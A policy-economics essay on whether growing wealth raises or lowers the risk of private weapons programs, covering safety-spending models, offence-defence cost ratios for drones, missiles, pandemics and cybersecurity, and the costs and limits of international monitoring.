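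Jones also makes a rougher estimate, which assumes that raising safety spending by 1 per cent lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level. This gives spending of 1.8 per cent of GDP. Dividing by ten to correct for the same problem leaves about 0.18 per cent, or 55 billion dollars a year for the United States. The result is above zero only because of the assumption about how effective the first dollars are.

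Actual spending is much lower than 55 billion dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent about 100 million dollars a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite the figure, think it is probably a great underestimate, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures that also serve other purposes. For example, the American government's nuclear nonproliferation programs had a budget of about 2.6 billion dollars in 2024, which is still less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of GDP. If more money would buy more safety, the gap suggests that governments spend too little.

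Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard from AI. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory has 30 months to develop its final model and must cut that model's hazard by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, devoting all its computing power to safety would achieve this cut in about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, the cut would take more than 34 months, and the laboratory would miss its deadline however much it valued safety.

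Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call current safety efforts vastly insufficient. Their calculations cover AI that escapes human control but leave out misuse by malevolent people, which is the danger the growth argument is about. Jones's 2025 estimate covers both dangers but does not separate them. So neither work shows how much society should spend to stop private weapons programs.

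### Technology, new goods and free riders

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model makes hazard rise with consumption, when the most important risks come from technology. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 17 per cent, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics about 3. Neither would result from people consuming too much, so producing fewer consumer goods would not, for example, make a dangerous virus harder to design.

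Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, largely addresses this objection. It still assumes that β is greater than α, so that a society can always make itself safer by spending the gains from new technology on protection. They offer little evidence for this hopeful assumption.

The growth argument falls between the two models. It concerns weapons that already exist, so wealth can raise the danger even if technology doesn't advance, much as in Aschenbrenner's original model. But what matters is the wealth of the few people or firms who could pay for a program. Their number could stay the same even if total consumption doubled, or rise even if total consumption stayed flat.

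Trammell raises another difficulty in separate work on new products. Richer people buy things that did not exist before, as well as more of the same things, and the sushi example leaves this out. A rich Victorian could buy plenty of silk and silver but not a flight to Australia or a video call. If new goods keep appearing, a further dollar of consumption may stay nearly as attractive as before, and people will be less willing to give it up for safety. In the model, this means a lower γ. If γ fell to 0.5, the hazard would settle at five times its current level instead of dropping towards zero.

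However, some new goods, such as new medicines and safety devices, make safety spending more attractive. Nobody knows which kind of new good will dominate in an economy transformed by AI. Estimates of γ from past behaviour may not help much, because they mostly show how people respond to small changes in income while the range of goods stays the same.

Even people who want more safety may not get it if they have to pay for it collectively. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, makes this point in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If one country reduces the risk to humanity, every country benefits, but only that country pays. Similarly, firms profit from making technology more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to others. Voters also rarely reward governments for preventing a disaster.

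Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars and removes a one-in-a-million risk of death for everyone on Earth, saving about 8,000 lives on average. Only about 28 of those lives would be Australian. At 10 million dollars per life, saving them is worth 280 million dollars, so Australia would not pay for the measure alone if it counted only its own people. The United States would save about 340 of its own people, a benefit worth 3.4 billion dollars, so it would pay unless it expected another country to do so first.

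The idea of a Kuznets curve for risk comes partly from pollution, which shows the same pattern. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which mostly harms people in the same region, have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970. World emissions of carbon dioxide, which affects everyone, reached a record in 2024. Protection against private weapons programs probably falls between these two cases. A bomb threatens a particular city, so a rich country has strong reasons to act alone to prevent an attack, whereas an engineered pandemic could reach every country.

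Rivalry between states can also outweigh the wish for safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. For example, the two Cold War superpowers were among the richest societies that had ever existed, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

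### When the danger comes from many capable actors

In all these models, either a single decision-maker sees the hazard and chooses how much to sacrifice, or the hazard depends on totals and averages. In the growth argument, the hazard depends on how many actors can afford and carry out a weapons program, and on how many of them want to. Those who want to don't share in society's sacrifice. If a government bans a risky activity, law-abiding firms give it up and bear the cost, but a group secretly building a weapon does not. The sacrifice reduces this danger only to the extent that it pays for finding and stopping such groups or limiting the damage they can do.

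Wealth might also make would-be builders more cautious. If they have the preferences Jones describes, they value their own lives more as they get richer, so fewer of them will take deadly risks. That may be one reason no billionaire is known to have tried to build such a weapon. But greater wealth would probably not deter the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would accept even great harm to themselves.

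The number of capable actors can replace consumption in Aschenbrenner's formula. If everyone becomes ten times richer while the price of a weapons program stays the same, the number of actors able to pay for one rises 14-fold with the earlier Pareto exponent of 1.15, or 32-fold with the earlier exponent of 1.5. A protection budget that takes a constant share of income rises only tenfold.

Suppose the share spent on protection rises in line with the value of life relative to consumption. The share then rises by a factor of 1.4 if γ is 1 and 11.5 if γ is 2. The table shows the resulting hazard as a multiple of today's, assuming that the proportion of capable actors who want a weapon stays the same.

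| Effect of protection spending | Rise in capable actors | Constant share | Share rises as with γ = 1 | Share rises as with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling it halves the hazard | 14-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Doubling it halves the hazard | 32-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.27 |
| Quadrupling it halves the hazard | 14-fold | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Quadrupling it halves the hazard | 32-fold | 10 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

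The hazard clearly falls in only two of the twelve cases. In both, people become much more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer, and protection spending works well. If either condition fails, greater wealth leaves society no safer, and in most cases less safe. The starting share also matters, because a society that already spent a tenth of its income on protection could not raise that share 11.5-fold.

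Faster growth would help in the two favourable cases because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, society would spend less time at the wealth levels where protection is still weak. In the cases where the hazard keeps rising with wealth, society never reaches a safer stage, so faster growth only brings the catastrophe sooner.

The figures also depend on governments raising their spending as soon as the danger appears. But as the largest fortunes pass the price of a program, the number of actors who can afford one can go from zero to several within a few years, and a government may not know it. At 30 per cent growth, private wealth would rise tenfold in about nine years, less time than many governments take to plan and build a large public project.

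Countries also differ in how much safety they want. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only about a fifth of the dollar amount the average American does. It would therefore be sensible for poorer countries to accept risks that richer ones refuse, especially in return for investment. A private builder needs only one willing host country, and OTRAG found one in Zaire and then another in Libya. Even if the average willingness to pay for safety, which drives the economic models, rose steeply, the least cautious government could still let a program go ahead.

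## Whether the same money buys more attack or more defence

Even people who value safety highly and outspend every attacker can still lose if stopping an attack costs much more than making one. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains from a given outlay. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turn the ratio over and extend it to other kinds of attack:

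R = D / A

D is what the defender spends, and A is the least an attacker must spend to overcome that defence. A higher R means an easier attack.

Suppose an attack costs one million dollars and an attacker can afford one. The defender has a billion dollars, 1,000 times as much, but has 5,000 targets that each cost a million dollars to protect, so it can protect only 1,000 of them. An attacker who can see which targets are protected picks one of the other 4,000 and succeeds, and one who picks at random succeeds four times in five. Protecting all 5,000 would cost five billion dollars.

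Now suppose both sides become ten times richer and prices stay the same. If protection is lasting, like a wall that no number of attacks can break, the defender can protect all 5,000 targets with half its money. If each unit of protection stops one attack and is then used up, like an interceptor missile, the attacker can aim all ten attacks at one target. The defender then needs ten units at every target, which would cost 50 billion dollars, and it can still afford to protect only a fifth of the targets. Lasting protection would also still cover only a fifth of the targets if their number grew tenfold. Growth therefore favours the defender in this example only if protection lasts and targets multiply more slowly than budgets.

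### Why more spending can help attack first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence can change simply because both sides spend more. Analysts have mostly treated it as a fixed property of an era's technology.

Their first model is of a ground invasion. In their example, the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one unit, the attacker meets a tenth of a unit at its chosen point, loses twice that, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at each point. The attacker can bring at most one unit to any point, which is exactly twice the defender's force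 there, so nothing gets through.

The second model is a search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Both sides find flaws at random. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens in both models when the two sides spend equally, with ten flaws in the software.

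| Units spent by each side | Force that breaks through | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Extra money helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defence when spending is low, but at high spending the defender has filled all the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as an example. France fortified part of its eastern border but not the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done better. They also argue that with much larger forces on both sides in 1944, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site in France, and the Normandy landings would have been harder.

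Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern. First, fully protecting a point defeats an attack there. Second, a defender that spends enough can fully protect every point. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a weak point. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point and succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability P, and a missile that gets past them hits its target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

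Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.8, Q is 1 and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. On average, that means 0.4 missiles in an attack of ten and 40 in an attack of a thousand, even though the defender has also bought a hundred times as many interceptors. A solid wall of interceptors would change this, but they would get in each other's way. Drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

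The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, a large assumption now that AI writes so much code. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

### One small attacker and many targets

These results compare two sides whose spending grows in proportion, but the growth argument is about a firm or group with far less money than the government it faces. In the invasion model, an attacker with a single unit gets through a ten-point front whenever the defender has fewer than five units. On a front of 5,000 points, the defender needs 2,500 units to stop the same attacker. Being 100 or 1,000 times richer helps the defender little until it has covered nearly the whole front, after which no attacker succeeds, large or small. The general pattern still holds, but a small attacker has a chance over a much wider range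 of spending.

Real protection is also imperfect, and even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts, as in Bostrom's statistical argument. If growth multiplied the number of attempts by 14, as it multiplied the number of capable actors in the earlier example, the chance of success per attempt would have to fall to about a fourteenth of what it was to keep the overall risk the same.

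Nuclear weapons don't meet the first condition, because nothing can protect a city from a bomb that has already arrived. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to later work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that defining a single overall balance is feasible or even desirable, since the term can refer to the damage done, the incentive to attack or the difficulty of attacking. Comparing particular kinds of attack is more informative.

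### Missiles and drones

In September 2025 the US Army ordered 1,970 of the newest Patriot interceptors, with related equipment, for 9.8 billion dollars, or about five million each. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds, is usually estimated to cost 20,000 to 50,000 dollars. At those prices, a Patriot interceptor costs 100 to 250 times as much as the drone it shoots down. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies fired billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days during the 2026 war with Iran.

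The Ukrainian interceptor drones in that title reverse the cost ratio between attack and defence. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a race in the United States and India to build similar interceptors for about 5,000 dollars.

| Attack | Price in dollars | Defence | Price in dollars | Defence cost per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone | 20,000–50,000 | One Patriot interceptor | 5 million | 100–250 |
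| Shahed-type drone | 20,000–50,000 | One newer interceptor drone | 5,000 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Shahed-type drone | 20,000–50,000 | One Ukrainian interceptor drone | 1,000 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Short-range ballistic missile | About 3 million | Two Patriot interceptors | 10 million | About 3 |

The price of a ballistic missile is a rough outside estimate for a Russian Iskander. Defenders often fire two interceptors at each missile. Interceptor drones also miss, but even if only one in five hit, Ukraine would spend 5,000 dollars on interceptors for each Shahed destroyed, far less than the Shahed itself costs.

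Defenders thus took drone defence from ruinously expensive to cheap within a few years by changing the weapon, without having to outspend anyone. This works because attack drones are slower than ballistic missiles. StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2026) describes the drones as propeller-driven and relatively slow. Cheaper defences against ballistic missiles are also on the way. Sampson's *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor missile* (2026) reports that the company introduced a less expensive Patriot interceptor in July 2026. Livingstone's *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway* (2026) reports that officials hoped to have some rival systems in use by the end of the year. It is unclear whether these systems will cost less than the missiles they stop.

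Prices per shot leave out the cost of defending many sites. Twenty interceptor drones at each of 5,000 sites would cost only 100 million dollars at the Ukrainian price, but every site would also need sensors and a crew, and crews get more expensive as an economy grows unless machines replace them. A new Patriot battery costs about 1.1 billion dollars with its missiles. One at each site would cost 5.5 trillion dollars, though a battery can cover several nearby sites.

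The American system against long-range missiles is a real example of a very rich defender facing a poor attacker. It has cost more than 50 billion dollars, well above North Korea's yearly output. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, cover the whole United States and have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each interceptor has an independent 55 per cent chance of a hit, firing four at each warhead leaves a 4 per cent chance that the warhead gets through. At that rate the interceptors run out after 11 warheads, and North Korea may have about 50.

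A private builder would probably have only one or two weapons at first, so even this system might stop them if they came by missile. But the builder would have little reason to use a long-range missile, because a ship or lorry is cheaper and interceptors in Alaska cannot stop either.

### Pandemic protection

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Vaccines and drugs each work against particular germs and take months or years to develop. But some measures work against nearly any germ that spreads through the air, so defenders can install them without knowing which germ is coming.

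Clean indoor air is the most expensive of these. American commercial and public buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. Since 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five changes of clean air an hour. Suppose portable filters had to supply all of it, ceilings are nine feet high, and a filter unit that cleans 300 cubic feet a minute costs 250 dollars. The country would need about 240 million units, costing some 60 billion dollars. New filters and electricity, at 70 dollars a unit each year, would add about 17 billion dollars annually.

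This estimate is crude and leaves out homes. Ordinary ventilation already meets part of the need in many buildings, while fitting proper systems into old buildings can cost much more than plugging in a filter.

Protective equipment is much cheaper. A reusable respirator with spare filters costs around 50 dollars, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost 2.5 billion dollars. For early detection, Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that hospitals serving 30 per cent of Americans routinely sequence samples from emergency patients with respiratory illness. They estimated this would cost 400 to 800 million dollars a year. In their simulation, this network of hospitals had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a new virus resembling the one that causes Covid-19 by the time 79 people in the country had caught it.

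| Measure | Rough cost for the United States | Share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in commercial and public buildings | 60 billion dollars once, then 17 billion a year | 0.2%, then 0.06% |
| Respirators for essential workers | 2.5 billion dollars per stock | 0.01% |
| Sequencing in hospitals | 0.4 to 0.8 billion dollars a year | Under 0.003% |

All three would cost about 240 billion dollars over ten years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the American cost of Covid-19 at 16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output. On those figures, the measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of another such pandemic in the decade by 1.5 percentage points, even without counting the ordinary flu they would prevent. If output grew tenfold and floor space doubled, the filters would take a fifth of their present share of output. A richer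 society could easily afford such protection. Today's rich societies could afford it too, but most have not bought it, more because they are unwilling to pay for safety than because the price is too high.

These measures wouldn't stop every infection, but they could still end an outbreak. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once people cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Suppose clean air prevents 40 per cent of infections and respirators prevent half of the rest. Each case then leads to 0.9 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. For a germ as contagious as measles, where one case can lead to 15, people would have to prevent more than 93 per cent of infections, so the same measures would only slow the spread. Filters also do less for people standing close together and nothing against germs that don't travel through the air.

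Acting early matters as much as coverage. Cases can double every three days early in an outbreak, so detecting it a month sooner can mean acting when there are about a thousandth as many cases. The measures have to be in place by then, because nobody could make and install 240 million filters in a month.

### Computer security

Computer security is the only one of the three fields in which AI has already made skilled attacks cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Their AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run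 in large numbers. The agents can now find, within minutes, a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are easy to detect, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. Defenders therefore already know how to stop most of these attacks, but many have not done so. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about these slower organisations, notes that there have been more flaws than attackers could exploit. If so, attackers' limited time was protecting many organisations with poor security, and cheap AI labour removes that protection.

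Defenders have the same AI as attackers, but they cannot use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasons given by David Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and defence often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

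Project Glasswing shows that software flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, it had listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94 per cent of those.

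Far fewer flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the reported flaws were fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and 15 fixes to the ledger.

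The gap is real, but VulnCheck's count exaggerates it. Anthropic knows of released repairs for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, about 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck's figure of 217 counts only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, and that neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. More than half of the ledger's entries date from after early September, so many maintainers had had less than two months to respond.

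Human time is the main bottleneck. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and has sent maintainers thousands of reports without it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 of 34 such reports described no vulnerability at all. Accurate reports still leave maintainers with bugs to fix. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the software analysis tool radare2, says he received 372 reports in one batch and found no false positives. He runs the project alone, as a hobby. By his account, 271 fixes to the Firefox browser took more than 100 developers about two months, or up to three weeks of one person's time per fix. At a tenth of that effort, 372 fixes would take one person over two years.

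AI can also write the repairs, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from the first half of 2026 on repairing six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Six hard cases are a small sample, and the problem may not last because newer models are stronger.

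Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model omits this delay because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders found every flaw but repaired only 12 per cent of them, attackers could still use the other 88 per cent. The later stage that favours defence therefore depends on how fast people repair software and install the repairs. There has been progress on repair. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Once a good patch exists, copying it to a million machines costs almost nothing.

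### Coverage, speed and tolerance of failure

A software patch or an air filter stops many attacks, while an interceptor stops at most one. The cost of patches and filters therefore depends on the number of programs and buildings to protect, but the cost of interceptors also depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy. As both sides get richer, the defender gains most from defences like patches and filters, because extra spending on interceptors may only offset the attacker's extra weapons.

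Protection also has to be in place before the attackers appear. Early in 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its yearly output of Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Assuming a Pareto exponent of 1.15 and constant prices, the number of actors able to pay for a given weapons program would rise by about 27 per cent in that time if private fortunes grew by 3 per cent a year, and eightfold if they grew by 30 per cent. Automated factories might build interceptors and filters much faster, but they could not shorten the delays when a maintainer has to check a patch or a building owner doesn't want to pay.

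The fields differ most in how many failures of defence people can survive. Defence against nuclear weapons fails if even one gets through. By contrast, Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, some of them decoys, and Ukraine kept fighting. If 15 per cent got through, more than 7,500 did. Companies usually recover from a break-in, and an outbreak can die out even after many people catch the disease.

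Suppose people will accept a 10 per cent chance that at least one attack succeeds in a decade. If there is one attempt, the defender needs a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, but if there are a hundred, the defender needs a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. This need not be very expensive if defences fail independently. If each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time, the defender needs five per attack instead of two. But defences often fail for a shared reason, such as a sensor that misses the weapon altogether. If that happens in 1 per cent of attacks, no number of interceptors can stop more than 99 per cent.

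The argument that richer societies can protect themselves is therefore most convincing for airborne pandemics, where cheap, lasting measures cover everybody and can work even if imperfect. It is least convincing for a nuclear weapon hidden in a lorry, because a government could not afford to guard every road into every city closely enough to reliably stop it. The government's best chance is to find the weapons program before it produces a bomb.

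## Whether monitoring keeps up with the number of capable actors

The interception rate is the share of weapons programs that the authorities find and stop in time. Economic growth could raise it by making surveillance equipment cheaper and giving governments more money to spend on it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Monitoring the whole world at that ratio would take 46 million staff, and they would still miss most of what people do. Software can monitor everyone all the time with far fewer staff.

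### The price of watching everyone

Using deliberately Orwellian names, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the recording and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police.

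He writes that such a system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output, at about 140 dollars per person per year. That is a price technology might soon reach, not an estimate of the cost in 2019. It comes to about 2.4 cents per waking hour for the device, the data and the analysis.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for 2026, so the system would cost 1.16 trillion dollars a year. That is 0.91 per cent of world output, which is about 128 trillion dollars according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecast. When Bostrom wrote, the share was below 1 per cent only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, the share in 2019 was 1.2 per cent, calculated from the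 figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

| Case | Cost per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 140 dollars per person | 1.08 trillion dollars | 1.2% |
| 2026, 140 dollars per person | 1.16 trillion | 0.91% |
| 2026, price raised with inflation to about 180 dollars | 1.5 trillion | 1.2% |
| Economy ten times larger, 140 dollars per person | 1.16 trillion | 0.09% |
| Economy ten times larger, half the price is pay that rises tenfold | 6.4 trillion | 0.5% |

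The last two rows assume the population stays the same. Even if wages made up half the cost, a richer world could afford the system more easily.

The number of officers depends on how often the software raises an alarm. If it flagged each person once a week and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the system would need about 20 million officers. Paying them $58,000 each would use up the whole $1.16 trillion. With one alarm per person per year, fewer than 400,000 would be enough. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because many kinds of crime would nearly disappear.

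### What governments spend on monitoring now

Existing monitoring is much smaller. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. These checks are known as safeguards. The IAEA planned an operational regular budget of 435.8 million euros for 2025. Safeguards take roughly 165 million euros of that, somewhat under two-fifths, and the rest covers other work such as food safety. The whole budget is about 0.0004 per cent of world output, and the Panopticon would cost more than 2,000 times as much. The agency also listed 160.8 million euros of planned work that it had no money for.

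The IAEA (2025) reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, and that the number of facilities and the amount of nuclear material keep growing. Its head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, said that demand was rising but the system was coping. The IAEA's accounts show that member states' regular contributions rose by 2 per cent that year, slightly less than prices in the euro area. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year for nine years, it would reach about ten times its current size, while a budget still growing by 2 per cent a year would reach only 1.2 times its current size. If the number of nuclear facilities also grew tenfold, safeguards spending per facility would fall from about 127,000 euros to 15,000.

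Member states do not always pay even the agreed amount. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of the year's regular contributions, was still unpaid.

More money would not solve every problem, because inspectors also need access. The EU noted that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion in 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. By mid-2025, the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. But some states with little nuclear material still use an old version of a simplified agreement, which limits inspections so much that the agency no longer draws conclusions about them.

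The agency also has limited access in the countries where many of the richest firms are based. It applies safeguards only at selected facilities in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. Each country's own police and intelligence services would have to find a secret private program there. Their budgets are far larger than the agency's, but nobody publishes how much they spend looking for such programs.

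International monitoring of biological weapons is weaker still. The OPCW (2025), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has inspectors and a budget for 2026 and 2027. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a support unit with four posts. Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the convention's yearly budget of 1.4 million dollars was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the unit seeks voluntary contributions for some of its work, including helping African countries apply the convention. Biotechnology has grown greatly since the convention took effect in 1975, and no international body checks whether laboratories comply with the convention.

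In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. A working group in Geneva has been negotiating ways to strengthen the convention since 2023. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5 per cent of the text, with one five-day session left in December. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, was optimistic but warned that the process could collapse without an agreement.

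Even success in December would not produce inspectors, since the draft on verification mainly sets out what later talks should cover. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons less common than many people feared. If that is right, a shared rule can restrain governments without inspections, though it would do much less to restrain a private group that ignores the law.

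### Finding one plant among a million

Growth also makes a weapons program harder to notice, because the program becomes a smaller part of the economy. Oak Ridge used 0.9 per cent of US electricity during the Second World War. The United States now generates roughly 16 times as much, so the same load, about 280 megawatts, would be less than 0.06 per cent of the total and under a third of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. If electricity output grew another hundredfold, nobody would find such a plant just by looking for unusually large users.

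Suppose inspectors use a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent industrial sites. In an economy with 10,000 sites they get 100 false alarms, and in one with a million sites they get 10,000. If one site hides a real program and the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, about one alarm in 110 is real in the smaller economy and one in 11,000 in the larger. If each alarm takes one inspector 20 working days to investigate, clearing them all within a year takes about nine inspectors in the smaller economy and 900 in the larger.

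An economy with a hundred times as many factories could easily pay 900 inspectors. Getting them into 10,000 sites whose owners have done nothing wrong would be harder. Inspecting only the sites that a second test also flagged could reduce the number of visits. If the second test also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, independently of the first, only 100 false alarms would remain. But if each test catches 90 per cent of real programs, both would flag only 81 per cent, so the share that escapes would rise from 10 to 19 per cent.

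Very fast growth would also leave inspectors with fewer past records to compare against. If the number of sites grows by 3 per cent a year and none close, about 3 per cent of them are less than a year old. At 30 per cent growth, that share is about 23 per cent. But automated factories might be close copies of one another, which would make an unusual one easier to spot. AI could also compare satellite images, electricity use, deliveries and company accounts across every site, which no human staff could do. So whether false alarms grow with the economy depends on how quickly the tests improve, which nobody has measured for secret industrial programs.

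### How few attempts could slip through

The number of catastrophes to expect each year is

E = N × a × m

where N is the number of capable actors, a is the yearly chance that each of them attempts a program, and m is the share of attempts that nobody intercepts. Suppose there are 1,000 capable actors, a is one in 10,000 and m is 10 per cent. Then there is one attempt every ten years and one catastrophe a century, so E is 0.01.

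If everyone becomes ten times richer and the program's price stays the same, the number of capable actors could rise 32-fold, the higher of the earlier Pareto estimates. There would then be about three attempts a year. With m still at 10 per cent, a catastrophe would happen about every three years. To keep E at 0.01, m would have to fall to about 0.3 per cent, which means stopping 997 attempts in every 1,000 instead of 900.

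| What changes | Catastrophes per year if m stays at 10% | Value of m that keeps E at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 10% |
| Capable actors rise 14-fold | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| Capable actors rise 32-fold | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| They rise 32-fold, and newcomers are a tenth as likely to try | 0.04 | 2.4% |
| They rise 32-fold, and newcomers are ten times as likely to try | 3.1 | 0.03% |

All the starting values are invented. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 is slightly above the upper limit estimated from the record of billionaires, so it is pessimistic for individuals like them, but it may be too low for groups like Aum. Nobody knows what share of private programs is intercepted today. The police did not identify Aum's weapons programs before its first attack, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

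The formula also counts every attempt that escapes monitoring as a catastrophe, although many would fail even if nobody stopped them. If nine in ten failed, now and in the future, there would be a tenth as many catastrophes, but m would still have to fall 32-fold to keep the number from rising. If AI lowered the failure rate from nine in ten to five in ten, m would have to fall to about 0.06 per cent.

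AI could also shorten programs, which would give inspectors less time to find them. If inspectors have a 37 per cent chance of finding a program in each year it runs, about 10 per cent of five-year programs escape detection. If automated construction cut the time to one year, 63 per cent would escape. With 32,000 capable actors, that would mean about two catastrophes a year. To bring m, the share of programs that escape, down to 0.3 per cent, inspectors would need a 68 per cent chance each year of finding a five-year program, or a 99.7 per cent chance of finding a one-year program.
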